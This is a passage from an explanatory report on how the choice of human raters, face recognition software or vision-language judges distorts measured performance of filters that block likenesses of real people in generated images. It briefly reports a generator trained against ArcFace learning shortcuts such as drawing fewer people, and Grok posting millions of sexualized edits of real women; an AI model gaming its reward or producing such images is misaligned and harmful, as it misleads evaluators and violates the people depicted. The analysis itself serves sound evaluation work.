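Suppose a filter protects white and East Asian women equally well, and nearly all the raters are white. The raters will probably mistake more lookalikes for the East Asian women than for the white women, and miss more true likenesses of them. If few true likenesses but many lookalikes get past the filter, the false acceptances will outnumber the misses, and the filter will seem to protect East Asian women less. If many true likenesses get through, the misses may outnumber the false acceptances, which would make the filter seem to protect East Asian women better.

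The same errors can hide a real gap in protection. A filter might let through more pictures of East Asian women than of white women, but if raters fail to recognize enough of the East Asian women, the published rates will be equal.

The size of the other-race effect depends on which groups are involved, so there is no standard correction for it. Töredi and colleagues report that in Lee and Penrod's analysis, white participants showed a larger effect with Hispanic faces than with Black or Asian faces, while Asian participants showed no significant effect with Hispanic faces. A correction based on one combination of rater and face groups could make the errors for another combination worse.

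Raters with similar experience can also agree on a wrong answer. Meissner and Brigham recount a case in Tallahassee, Florida, in which five white eyewitnesses identified Black men as participants in a deadly robbery. Prosecutors presented the number of witnesses as proof, and two of the men were convicted on eyewitness testimony and coerced confessions. Investigators later found the actual perpetrators, who were convicted on evidence that included fingerprints.

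Raters from different groups make some, but not all, of the same mistakes. For Black and white faces, Wang and colleagues found that Asian and white participants mostly struggled with the same pairs, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.91. For Asian faces, the correlations were only 0.52 on same-person pairs and 0.38 on different-person pairs. An evaluator who had used only white raters would therefore have mislabeled some Asian pairs that Asian raters found easy. An evaluator can measure how much this matters in a particular test by including pictures with known answers from each target group and reporting results separately for each group of raters.

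## Do human ratings and face recognition software agree on generated faces?

Many researchers score generated faces with face recognition software instead of human raters, and often justify this by reporting that its scores agree with people's judgments. The evidence for this is mixed. In one study of 100 public figures, software scores and crowdworkers' ratings tended to rise together. In another study, raters almost always preferred the image that the software scored lower.

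### From a face to a score

In the version of ArcFace that Alper and colleagues used for the NAMESAKES study, a detector finds the face and marks points on it, such as the corners of the eyes. The software then rotates and scales the picture so that every face is in the same position, and a neural network converts the result into a vector of 512 numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow. The network learned from photographs sorted by person to produce arrows that point in similar directions for pictures of the same person.

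The cosine of the angle between two arrows measures how alike the faces are. If every arrow has length 1, the cosine is the sum of the products of matching numbers:

cos(u, v) = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u₅₁₂v₅₁₂

The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If each face had only two numbers, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) would score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, while (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) would score 0.

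Somebody has to set the threshold score at which the software counts two faces as the same person, which is its response criterion. *Resolving the Identity Crisis in Text-to-Image Generation* (Borse, Farhadzadeh and colleagues, 2025) counts two faces as the same identity if they score 0.5 or above. The exact threshold matters little for typical pairs of real photographs. *MYSTIQUE* (Cheng, Hyde and colleagues, 2026) compared one photograph of each of 240 people with 24 other photographs of the same person, and the average score was 0.677. The average was 0.011 when the comparison was with photographs of somebody else.

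Generated faces often score between those two averages. Cheng's team compared its own face-swapping program most closely with eight others, whose average scores ranged from 0.394 to 0.715. Alper and colleagues describe two models as reproducing the actress Casey Wilson's identity more faithfully than two others. The better pair scored above 0.37, and the worse pair below 0.07. A threshold of 0.3 would accept the better pair's pictures of her, but a threshold of 0.5 could reject the pictures from all four models.

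A threshold that works on photographs may also fail on generated faces because of what the software measures. Cheng and colleagues point out that developers train face recognition software to decide whether two photographs show the same person, not to measure how closely two faces resemble each other. The software tolerates poor image quality, so it can miss fine detail. It also responds little to the shape of the face, though hairstyle and hair color can affect the score. Ignoring small differences helps it match photographs of one person taken on different days, but is a weakness when a generated face has the right eyes and the wrong jaw.

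Thresholds don't transfer between programs either. The real photographs that averaged 0.677 on ArcFace averaged 0.656 on AdaFace and 0.736 on FaceNet, two other face recognition programs. *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (Ren, Zhang and Xia, 2026) reports the share of images that would pass at each of many thresholds instead of choosing one. Readers can then see whether a ranking depends on the threshold, but not which threshold corresponds to a person recognizing the face. Ren and colleagues work for Phota Labs, whose own product is in the comparison.

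### Portraits of the famous and the obscure

Alper and colleagues took the 1,269 public figures in NAMESAKES from English Wikipedia and measured their fame by page views. The study's main measure, reference similarity, is the average ArcFace score between a model's four pictures of a person and one photograph of that person. This average can be low even when one picture is an excellent likeness, as might happen with scores of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, which average 0.25.

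More famous people, as measured by page views on English Wikipedia, tended to have higher reference similarity, with correlations from 0.36 to 0.53 depending on the model. Fame therefore accounts for about 13% to 28% of the variation in reference similarity. Page views are an imperfect guide to how often a face appeared in a model's training data, and some people with widely read pages are rarely photographed.

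The researchers also wanted to detect memorization without a photograph, because a private person may not want to upload one. Their method assumes that if a model has memorized a face, its four pictures for that person's name should look like one another and unlike its pictures for other names. Together, these two clues explained 58% of the variation in reference similarity for SDXL-Base, the model with the clearest results, and 33% to 44% for the other three models.

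As another check on the method, the team altered each name slightly, turning Jodie Foster into "Jolie Fuster", and tested whether the clues could separate real names from altered ones. For SDXL-Base, accuracy was 79% overall, 90% for the more famous half of the list and 70% for the less famous half. That drop would be expected if the model had never learned the obscure faces, since it would then have to invent a face for the real name too.

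The table gives SDXL-Base results by group. The middle column shows how often the method would rank a random real name above a random altered one, where guessing would give 0.50. The last column comes from the crowdworker study.

| Group | Share of variation in reference similarity explained | Real names ranked above altered names | Correlation between ArcFace and human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
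| Asian | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| Black | 0.39 | 0.96 | 0.44 |
| Hispanic/Latino | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| White | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Men | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Women | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

The method did worst for Black public figures in the first test and best for them in the second. Alper and colleagues suggest this may be because ArcFace supplies both the clues and the answers in the first test, so the answers become unreliable if ArcFace is less accurate for Black faces. In the second test, the names supply the answers. Alper and colleagues also note that an altered name may suggest a different ethnicity from the original, which would make the two easier to tell apart. The Black group was also small, with 65 names in the first test compared with 901 for white people.

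### What the crowdworkers rated

The human study used 100 public figures, balanced by demographic group and spread across levels of fame. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw a name and a real photograph and said whether they recognized the person. They then compared the photograph with a picture from SDXL-Base and rated the similarity from 1 (different person) to 5 (same person). Workers were paid $0.50 for a batch of 25 public figures, which took about three minutes, or roughly seven seconds per figure for both questions.

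The correlation between the ratings and reference similarity was 0.56, so each accounts for about 31% of the variation in the other. With 100 people, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.41 to 0.68. The true agreement may have been somewhat stronger, because workers rated one generated picture per person while reference similarity averages four.

The lower correlations for Asian and Black faces in the table show only that people and ArcFace agree less about those faces. Alper and colleagues attribute the gap to ArcFace being less accurate for these groups, but the workers or the model that generated the faces could also have caused it. The workers may have been subject to the other-race effect, and the researchers did not analyze who the workers were. If the model had memorized few of the Asian celebrities, nearly all their pictures would be poor likenesses, and correlations shrink when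 there is little variation.

The gap may be due to chance. If each racial group had about 25 people, the confidence interval would run from −0.04 to 0.66 for Asian faces and from 0.49 to 0.88 for white faces, and the difference would narrowly miss statistical significance.

The question about recognition could have shown whether people who know a face agree with ArcFace more or less than strangers do, but the published correlations combine both groups. The workers also saw the name when they answered, so some may have known the name without being able to identify the face, which the Croatian study of famous faces found happens often.

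The researchers hid one control pair, two real photographs of the same person, in each batch to catch careless workers. They excluded anyone who rated it below 4, which removed two of 38 batches. A worker who clicked at random would still have passed 40% of the time, and one who clicked 5 every time would have passed too. A second control pair showing two different people would have caught workers who always clicked 5.

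### A swapped face that outscores a photograph

Cheng and colleagues, some of whom work at Netflix, developed MYSTIQUE for film production. It puts one person's face into a picture of another, for example to replace a stunt double's face with the actor's. They compared it with other face-swapping programs using both ArcFace and human raters, and the two measures gave very different rankings.

In each trial, a rater saw three photographs of the target person, the picture that received the new face, and two unlabeled results, one of them from MYSTIQUE. The rater chose which result looked more like the target and which looked more realistic. Forty-two raters made 1,726 likeness choices comparing MYSTIQUE with the eight programs below. MYSTIQUE's ArcFace score was 0.601.

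| Program | ArcFace score | Trials in which raters preferred MYSTIQUE's likeness |
|---|---|---|
| InSwapper | 0.715 | 98% |
| DreamID-V | 0.550 | 79% |
| GHOST | 0.548 | 99% |
| HifiFace | 0.528 | 100% |
| Face-Adapter | 0.501 | 73% |
| SimSwap | 0.500 | 97% |
| BlendFace | 0.487 | 92% |
| FaceDancer | 0.394 | 81% |

InSwapper had a higher ArcFace score than a real photograph of the target (0.677), yet raters preferred MYSTIQUE's result in 98% of trials. FaceDancer had the lowest ArcFace score but did third best with raters. Across the eight programs, the rank correlation between ArcFace score and success with raters is about −0.29, so programs with higher scores tended to do slightly worse with raters. With only eight programs, this correlation could easily be chance, but it does not support using ArcFace to rank them.

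A fake can outscore a photograph partly because InSwapper takes the target's ArcFace vector as input, and in this test that input was the average of vectors from 24 photographs. The angle and lighting of any single photograph move its vector away from the person's average, whereas InSwapper worked from the average itself. When InSwapper was given only one photograph, its output scored 0.606.

InSwapper also tends to keep the jawline of the person whose face it replaces. Cheng and colleagues measured this with computer-rendered characters, for which they knew the correct face shape exactly. On a scale where 0 means none of the old jawline carries over and 1 means all of it does, InSwapper scored 0.81 and MYSTIQUE 0.34. Raters may have correctly noticed a wrong jaw that barely affected the ArcFace score.

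But the raters may also have been judging picture quality. InSwapper produces faces only 128 pixels wide, and raters found MYSTIQUE's results more realistic than InSwapper's in 98% of trials. They also preferred MYSTIQUE's likeness in 98%. Across all 14 programs in the full study, raters picked the same image for both questions 87% of the time. They chose MYSTIQUE's image as the better likeness in 95% of the trials where they found it more realistic, but in only 43% of those where they found the other image more realistic. A good program may be better at both, so these data don't show whether realism influenced the likeness answers.

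Raters were not very consistent with each other either. Two raters who saw the same pair of images chose the same likeness 82% of the time. Because most choices favored MYSTIQUE, they would have agreed 72.6% of the time by chance, so kappa was only 0.34.

The difference between this study and NAMESAKES probably has much to do with the range of images. NAMESAKES included everything from strong likenesses to invented faces unrelated to the person, and software and people can both tell those extremes apart. Every program in the MYSTIQUE study had photographs of the target and was used to reproduce the face. ArcFace may therefore be useful for testing whether a model has learned a face at all, but a poor way to choose between two fairly good likenesses.

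### Why a preference is not a verdict

An evaluator of a likeness filter needs to know whether an image shows a particular person. Raters in the MYSTIQUE study instead had to choose one of two images and could not answer "neither" or "both". Even if both images looked like strangers, raters could have chosen the one that looked slightly more like the person 98% of the time.

The losing image may also be a good likeness. Suppose someone uses InSwapper to put a woman's face into a sexual image, and her colleagues recognize her immediately. The harm is the same even if another program would have reproduced her jaw more accurately. An evaluator who took the 98% as evidence that InSwapper's images are not likenesses would undercount victims.

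Ren and colleagues improve on one part of this design by accepting judgments only from the ten people who agreed to be subjects and from others who know them personally. But these raters also compare two images at a time, and their overall preference covers image quality and how well the program followed instructions as well as likeness. As in the earlier design, this limits what the preference can show about identity.

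### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and answers in text. It can look for thousands of people without a reference photograph of each, which makes it attractive for large evaluations. In *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model at Sony AI to test 14 image generators on 201 names in five categories, including celebrities, superheroes and commercial logos.

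To choose a model as the judge, the team collected 14,809 images, 5,928 from the web and 8,881 from a generator. People checked whether each image showed the intended person, character or logo, and found that 6,885 did. The team then tested 14 vision-language models on these images and chose Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, which had the highest accuracy, 67.7%. Answering "no" every time would have been right for 53.5% of the images.

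The researchers also report an F1 score of 71.3%, which combines sensitivity with the share of "yes" answers that are right. Together with the image counts, the two figures imply that the judge answered "yes" for about 86% of the images that showed the target and about 48% of those that did not, so its sensitivity was fairly high but its specificity was close to chance.

Some of those false alarms may have been correct, because the model answered a broader question than the human checkers did. The checkers looked for one particular target, while the model had to say whether the image contained any celebrity, character or logo. If a web search for an actor returned a photograph of his co-star, the checker would mark it "no" and the model could rightly answer "yes". The 67.7% also covers all five categories together, so it does not measure how well the model recognizes faces.

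An evaluator also cannot use these error rates to correct the main results. When prompts described a celebrity without giving the name, the judge found recognizable content in only 1% to 4% of images from FLUX.1-dev, a generator that never refused a request. With a 48% false positive rate, the judge would have flagged far more, so it must have behaved very differently on these images than on the validation set. The size of the difference is unknown because Hoag and colleagues did not have people label the scored images.

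This makes one of their main findings hard to interpret. Of the five categories, celebrities had by far the lowest measured appearance rate, even though generators refused requests for them less often than for most other categories. In one illustrative set of 56 requests for the actor Daniel Craig, the generators refused 7 and the judge found a recognizable result in 19. The other 30 pictures could be of generic men, or some could be likenesses the judge missed. In similar sets, the judge found Wonder Woman 40 times and the Apple logo 34 times.

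Hoag and colleagues suggest that some of their written descriptions of celebrities were too generic to identify anyone, and that developers may have removed celebrities from training data or altered their faces. Both explanations are plausible, but the judge also had to name each subject from memory, and it could use a superhero's costume but only an actor's face. It was instructed to answer "no" if the picture was too generic to name. The researchers warn that the model probably recognizes mainstream subjects better than obscure ones. Such a judge would nearly always answer "no" for a private woman, however good the likeness.

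### Circular validation

Validation is circular when a program helps produce the answers later used to test it. Borse and colleagues at Qualcomm trained an image generator to avoid repeating faces in group scenes, rewarding it when ArcFace, a face recognition program, scored the faces in a picture as dissimilar. They then used ArcFace to measure the improvement. The share of images without duplicate faces rose from 48.2% to 98.6%.

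A generator trained this way could learn to draw faces that ArcFace scores as different but people see as the same. It did learn other shortcuts, such as drawing fewer people than the prompt requested. To check for a mismatch between ArcFace and human judgment, the researchers showed 25 participants 22 pairs of images and asked which image in each pair had less similar faces. They report that participants' choices had a correlation of 1.0 with the paper's measure of duplicates and 0.91 with average ArcFace similarity.

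With only 22 pairs, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be as low as 85% even if people and software agreed on every pair. The pairs were probably easy ones too. If the researchers calculated the correlation image by image, a perfect result requires exactly one image in every pair to contain duplicates. The original generator avoided duplicates in about half of its images, so a random sample of 22 pairs would almost never meet that condition. The participants judged how similar the faces in one picture were to each other, not whether a face belonged to a particular person.

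Circular scoring does not always explain a result. The photo-protection tool in *No Way To Steal My Face* alters a photograph to lower its similarity to the original, as measured by FaceNet and by CLIP, a general-purpose image model. FaceNet is also one of the three programs whose average score measures the tool's success. But with one generator, a version that targeted only CLIP lowered that average from 0.582 to 0.217, about as much as a version that targeted only FaceNet, which lowered it to 0.222. CLIP had no part in the scoring, so circular scoring cannot explain most of the drop.

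Software can also affect a result before anyone scores an image. Cheng and colleagues used ArcFace and AdaFace to remove mislabeled photographs from their test set, and kept only pictures that AdaFace rated close to the person's typical appearance. This filtering can also remove unusual photographs of the right person, so the score of 0.677 for a real photograph is probably higher than it would be for a random selection of someone's pictures.

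Validation would be most circular if an evaluator used raters to validate software and used the same software to choose the raters. Suppose a screening test has 50 pairs of images, and the software supplies the answer key but gets 10 pairs wrong. A rater who judges all 50 correctly matches the key on 40, or 80%. Another rater makes the same 10 mistakes as the software and 4 more, so he matches it on 46, or 92%. With a pass mark of 85%, the evaluator would reject the perfect rater and hire the one who made 14 mistakes. If the evaluator then compared the software with the raters who passed, the two would agree closely, and the software's 10 errors would look like correct answers.

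Records of who is in each photograph would prevent this, because they don't come from the software or the raters. The control pair in the NAMESAKES study was a screening question based on such records. But these records exist only for real photographs, so researchers can use them to check whether a rater or a program is good at matching real faces, but not whether either is right about a generated one.

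## How far does the choice of rater move a filter's measured performance?

A likeness filter's true recall is the share of real likenesses that it blocks. An evaluator who relies on raters instead measures the share of images the raters accepted as likenesses that the filter blocks. If the raters make mistakes, the two figures can differ widely, and using new raters can change the published result even though the filter is the same. Medical researchers have this problem when they judge a new diagnostic test by an older one that is sometimes wrong, and their formulas apply here too.

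### Independent errors

Suppose a generator makes 10,000 images and 1,000 of them show a certain actor. A filter with 95% sensitivity and 98% specificity blocks 950 of the likenesses and, by mistake, 180 of the other 9,000 images. Raters with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity label all 10,000. They judge that 800 of the likenesses and 900 of the other images show the actor, so the evaluator believes there are 1,700 likenesses.

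We assume that the filter and the raters err independently given the truth, so the filter is as likely to block a likeness the raters miss as one they accept, and likewise for images of other people. Of those 1,700 images, the filter then blocks 95% of the 800 likenesses (760 images) and 2% of the 900 images of other people (18 images). Its measured recall is 778 / 1,700, or about 46%, although its true recall is 95%.

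In general, let p be the share of images that are likenesses, S and T the filter's sensitivity and specificity, and s and t the raters' sensitivity and specificity. Then:

measured recall = [p·s·S + (1 − p)(1 − t)(1 − T)] / [p·s + (1 − p)(1 − t)]

The table keeps the filter and the images fixed and changes only the raters.

| Raters' sensitivity | Raters' specificity | Likenesses accepted | Other images accepted | Accepted images that the filter blocked | Measured recall |
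|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 800 | 900 | 778 | 46% |
| 80% | 100% | 800 | 0 | 760 | 95% |
| 100% | 90% | 1,000 | 900 | 968 | 51% |
| 95% | 99% | 950 | 90 | 904 | 87% |

If raters miss a fifth of the likenesses but never accept a wrong face, the filter's measured recall is still exactly right, because the likenesses they accept are a fair sample. Measured recall is 51% when raters catch every likeness but also accept 10% of the other faces. False alarms cause most of the error because the other images outnumber the likenesses by nine to one. In the first row, 922 of the images the filter passed are counted as missed likenesses, but only 40 of them show the actor. The filter correctly passed the other 882.

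Even a flawless filter would have a measured sensitivity of only 47% with the raters in the first row, because only 800 of the 1,700 images they labeled as likenesses are real likenesses. A filter that blocked every image would score 100%. Measured specificity falls only from 98% to about 96%, so the raters' error is hard to detect from specificity.

Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, gives a similar example, in which the reference labels are 90% accurate, 10% of cases are positive, and a classifier with a true recall of 80% appears to have a recall of 50%. Foody also points out that recall depends on how common positive cases are only when the labels are imperfect. With the 80% and 90% raters, the filter's measured recall would be about 85% if half of the images were likenesses and about 9% if only 1% were. Two laboratories could therefore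 test the same filter with equally good raters and publish very different results because one had chosen prompts that produced more likenesses.

The raters' error rates here are assumptions, and the real false alarm rate could be well below 10% if few of the generated faces resemble the target.

### Working back to the true figure

An evaluator who knows how often the raters accept wrong faces can correct for it. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021) tested one such correction, by Staquet and colleagues, in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*. In the example, the raters accept 10% of wrong faces and the filter blocks 1,130 images. The evaluator subtracts 10% of all the images from the number the raters accepted (1,700 − 1,000 = 700) and 10% of the blocked images from the number that were both accepted and blocked (778 − 113 = 665). The corrected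 recall is 665 / 700, or 95%, which is the true value.

A test's estimated sensitivity can depend heavily on how errors in the reference are corrected. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues reanalyzed data on a test for precancerous cells in 261 patients with HIV, where the reference was a biopsy with 74% sensitivity and 91% specificity. Staquet's method raised the test's apparent sensitivity from 65% to 89%, while Brenner's lowered it to 50%. Brenner's formula has the same form as the one for measured recall above, so applying it to measured figures in effect adds the reference's errors a second time. Of the two methods, only Staquet's recovered the true values in simulations with independent errors.

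Staquet's method still requires an accurate value for the raters' specificity. If the true value is 90%, entering 92% gives a corrected recall of 76%, and entering 88% gives an impossible 128%. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues warn of such results when fewer than 10% of cases are positive, and likenesses will often be rarer than that. The formulas in Sherwin's *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* (2022) also require the reference's error rates. An evaluator could estimate those rates by testing the raters on real photographs, but the rates may differ for generated faces.

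*Assessing Diagnostic Tests* offers a correction that uses the experts' kappa instead of their error rates. Kappa is easier to obtain, but it misses errors that the experts share, as the two hypothetical raters in the first section showed.

### When filter and raters miss the same likenesses

The filter's errors and the raters' errors are probably not independent when both look at the same picture. Both can fail on a face in deep shadow or in the far background, as happened with the smallest blurred mugshots in the experiment by Merino's team.

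Suppose the filter and the raters miss the same 200 of 1,000 likenesses. The raters accept the other 800 and no wrong faces, and the filter blocks 700 of those 800. True recall is 700 / 1,000, or 70%, but measured recall is 700 / 800, or 87.5%. Staquet's correction would not change the 87.5%, because it subtracts the raters' false alarms and they have none.

The size of the exaggeration depends on how much the filter's errors overlap with the raters'. If the errors were independent, the share of likenesses caught by both the filter and the raters would be 0.70 × 0.80 = 56%. The actual share is 70%, which is 14 points higher. Dividing those 14 points by the raters' sensitivity of 0.80 gives 17.5 points, the gap between measured and true recall.

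Even a moderate correlation between a new test's results and the reference test's can make the new test look more accurate than it is. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example in which the reference test detects half of the true cases and gives no false alarms. If the two tests' results have a correlation of 0.4 among people who have the disease, a true sensitivity of 80% appears to be 96%.

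In *Performance of a deep-learning algorithm for referable thoracic abnormalities on chest radiographs*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021) tested software that looks for abnormalities in chest X-rays, using X-rays from people who had also had a CT scan, which shows far more detail. The scans revealed abnormalities in 618 people, and the software's sensitivity for these was 69.6%. At least one of three radiologists saw an abnormality in the X-rays of 405 of the 618. With those 405 as the reference standard, the software's sensitivity rose to 82.7%. The two percentages imply that it flagged only about 45% of the cases in which no radiologist saw an abnormality.

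Kim and colleagues defend the second standard as closer to ordinary practice, where most patients have no CT scan. An evaluator could similarly argue for using strangers as raters when the concern is deceiving strangers, since a likeness they don't notice won't deceive them. The argument fails for a fake nude that the depicted woman's colleagues would recognize.

Shared false alarms also inflate a filter's measured performance. Foody simulated a classifier no better than a coin toss and a reference standard that was wrong 30% of the time, always on cases the classifier also got wrong. If 10% of cases are positive, the classifier appears to have a recall of about 94%. Complete overlap is an extreme assumption, but a filter trained on the same raters' labels could share some of their errors.

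Raters' independent false alarms lower measured recall and shared misses raise it, so the two can cancel out. If the raters who missed the 200 likenesses had also accepted 200 wrong faces that the filter passed, measured recall would be 700 / 1,000, which matches the true 70% only by luck. Asking raters to recheck the filter's apparent misses would then make the measurement less accurate, because they would remove the 200 wrong faces but not see the 200 missed likenesses.

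### A demographic gap that the filter did not cause

Suppose the evaluator tests the first filter, which has 95% sensitivity and 98% specificity, on two groups of women. Each group has 10,000 images, 1,000 of them likenesses. The raters' sensitivity is 85% for both groups, but their specificity is 97% for women of their own racial group and 90% for the other group.

For their own group, the raters accept 850 likenesses and 270 wrong faces, and the filter blocks about 813 of these 1,120 images, or 73%. For the other group, they accept 850 likenesses and 900 wrong faces, and the filter blocks about 826 of the 1,750, or 47%. The evaluator would report that the filter protects the second group much less, although it treats both groups identically.

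A smaller difference between the raters' error rates would also change measured recall, which would be 90% with a specificity of 99.5% and 82% with a specificity of 98.5%. In the experiment by Wang's team, white and Asian participants' specificities for Asian faces differed by much more than that, though generated faces would probably be easier to reject than the face pairs used there.

The same raters could hide a real gap in recall between the two groups. If the filter's true recall were 61% for the raters' own group and 95% for the other, measured recall would be about 47% for both. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) proves more generally that a classifier that passes a fairness test on wrong labels can fail the same test on correct ones.

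A comparison between two groups can be unfair even if raters are equally accurate for both. If the raters' specificity were 97% for both groups but only 2% of the second group's images were likenesses, measured recall would be 73% for the first group and 36% for the second. The second group could have so few likenesses if the generator had memorized fewer faces from that group.

*Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) warns that errors in test labels make fairness audits unreliable, and cites a check that found errors in 30% of 1,000 labels sampled from a Google dataset on emotions. Label errors can also affect audits of face software. *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology* (Knott, Serna and colleagues, 2025) compared five commercial face recognition services and found lower accuracy for Asian women. To check the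 method, one researcher labeled about 60,000 web images by hand, at roughly 12 seconds each. If this person made more mistakes with Asian women's faces, the labels would exaggerate the gap.

That is less likely to explain the whole result because the annotator could consult information that came with an image, and because the team's automated labels, made without the hand labels, gave similar error rates. But the automated labels came from a majority vote of the services under test, so they could not reveal a mistake that most of the services shared.

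### When the better filter loses

An evaluator may not need an accurate recall figure if the aim is only to choose between two filters. Rater error sometimes leaves the ranking intact. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) sets out a result from 1988 by Angluin and Laird for labels that are wrong at random, at one rate for every image. If that rate is η, then on average:

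measured error = η + (1 − 2η) × true error

With 10% of labels wrong, filters that actually misclassify 3% and 5% of images appear to misclassify 12.4% and 14%. The more accurate filter is still expected to score better whenever the label error rate η is below one half, although a small test could reverse the order by chance.

This result covers overall error, but evaluators of filters often report recall. A filter that blocks too much can have higher measured recall than another filter even if it has lower sensitivity and lower specificity. Suppose a rival to the first filter has 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. With the 80% and 90% raters, it blocks 720 of the 800 likenesses they accepted and 180 of the 900 wrong faces. Its measured recall is 900 / 1,700, or 53%, compared with 46% for the better filter.

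The rival gains because the raters count some of its mistakes as successes. It blocks 18 percentage points more of the wrong faces, which make up 53% of the images the raters accepted, so it gains 9.5 points. It also blocks 5 points fewer of the true likenesses, which make up the other 47%, so it loses 2.4 points. If errors are independent, a reversal occurs whenever the gain exceeds the loss. It cannot occur when the two filters have the same specificity, because the gain is then zero.

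Reporting measured specificity as well would show the rival's weakness, since it scores about 78%, compared with 96% for the better filter. If errors are independent and raters do better than guessing, the sum of measured sensitivity and specificity always ranks filters in the same order as the sum of their true values.

Shared errors can reverse even that ranking. Suppose one filter examines the finished face and misses all 200 likenesses that the raters miss. Its true recall is 70%, but its measured recall is 87.5%. Another filter checks the photograph the user uploaded and catches 80% of likenesses regardless of how the face turned out, so its true and measured recall are both 80%. If both filters have the same specificity and the raters accept no wrong faces, the upload filter is better but appears worse.

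Simulations in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* fit this example. The measured difference between two tests was strongly biased only when one test's errors closely matched those of the reference standard and the other test's errors did not. Using raters who see only finished images as the reference will therefore tend to favor filters that judge faces as those raters do. A filter that checks uploads would get no credit for blocking the nudified picture with the wrong jaw, because most strangers would say it showed somebody else.

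### Studies that changed the raters

No published study appears to have scored the same likeness filter against labels from different groups of raters. *How Private is Private?*, a 2026 comparison of tools that disguise faces, for instance, used a single pool of 22 raters to judge whether the original and altered pictures showed the same person. Without such a study, the figures above for filters are illustrations, and nobody knows how large the effect is in practice.

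*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Automated Identity Masking (AIM) Methods with Human Perception* (Orsten-Hooge, Baragchizadeh and colleagues, 2019) tested eight ways of masking drivers' faces in video, using both 160 students and a neural network as judges. The students' d′ fell from 1.11 without a mask to between 0.16 and 0.59 with one, and the network's results were broadly similar. But the researchers already knew who was in each video, so they did not need the students' judgments as ground truth.

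The closest study of image filters concerns harm instead of identity. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) asked 637 raters from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity how harmful 1,000 generated images and their prompts were. Two automated filters, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma, missed many of the biased images that these raters found harmful. Depending on the group, simulated five-person panels of South Asian, Latino or Black raters flagged 24 to 28 of the 450 images in the bias category that panels of everyone else would probably have passed.

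Those differences are probably larger than they would be in ordinary use, because Rastogi and colleagues favored images on which trained raters had disagreed. People can also reasonably disagree about harm, but when two raters disagree about who posed for a photograph, at least one of them is wrong.

A medical study shows how much the choice of panel members can matter when positive cases are rare. In *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus*, Alsherbini, Armenta Salas and colleagues (2026) tested software that detects prolonged seizures in recordings of brain activity. Some of the researchers work for the software's manufacturer. Between five and seven experts reviewed each of 604 recordings, and at least 80% of them gave the same answer on 96.4% of the recordings. Yet the number of positive cases ranged from 4 to 18, depending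 on which three experts formed the panel.

When Alsherbini and colleagues left out one expert at a time, the software's measured sensitivity ranged from 66.7% to 100%, while its specificity stayed between 92.1% and 94.0%. At the lowest sensitivity, the software detected two of only three positive cases, so chance alone could account for much of the range. Measured sensitivity would be similarly unstable in likeness tests with few positives.

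Evaluators can show how much their results depend on the raters. In *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis* (2025), Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues scored one X-ray program separately against each of six radiologists. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) recommends scoring against each rater and averaging the results when the judgment is subjective, but finds no theoretically justified best practice when a true answer exists but is unknown. For likeness filters, an evaluator could ask raters whether they recognize the face, as Alper and colleagues did before each rating, and report results separately for those who do and those who do not. Similar results from both groups would not prove that the labels were right, since both groups could miss the same likenesses.

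## How far does the choice of rater move estimates of deepfake harm?

Someone counting deepfakes posted by others usually has only the images, with no record of whom each one targeted. A rater can usually tell whether an image is sexual, but often cannot tell whether the woman in it is a real person.

The best-documented example comes from the images that xAI's chatbot Grok posted on the social network X around New Year 2026. In late December, Elon Musk, whose company xAI owns X, announced a feature that let users edit any picture on X with one click. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between December 31 and January 8, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. X then restricted the feature to paying users and, a week later, limited its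 use for undressing real people. Several groups published estimates of the harm, and these differ mostly because the groups counted different things.

### What the totals counted

The research group AI Forensics published the earliest of the large image counts, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026). Bouchaud collected 20,000 images and used a small Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to classify each one by whether it showed a person, whether that person wore minimal attire such as underwear or a bikini, and whether a recognizable public figure was present.

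For *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) drew a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images. It counted photorealistic pictures of people in sexual poses, in revealing clothing (including swimwear), or with sexual fluids. CCDH used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to judge the images, according to Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026). Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 images, one to find women and the other to find sexual content. People then checked a selection.

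Other researchers based their counts on what users asked for. On January 8, The Guardian (2026) covered one by a researcher at Trinity College Dublin. *Grok'd*, by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), describes another count, of requests made in a single hour.

| Count | Dates | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | Dec 25–Jan 1 | Images of people in minimal attire | 53% |
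| Bouchaud | Dec 25–Jan 1 | Images with a public figure whom Gemini recognized | 6% |
| CCDH | Dec 29–Jan 8 | Photorealistic sexualized images of anyone | 65%, or about 3 million |
| Conger and colleagues | Jan 1–7, extended to Dec 31–Jan 8 | Sexualized images of women | At least 41%, or about 1.8 million |
| CIR | One hour on Jan 7 | Requests to edit a picture of a person | 1,625 requests, 72% about women |

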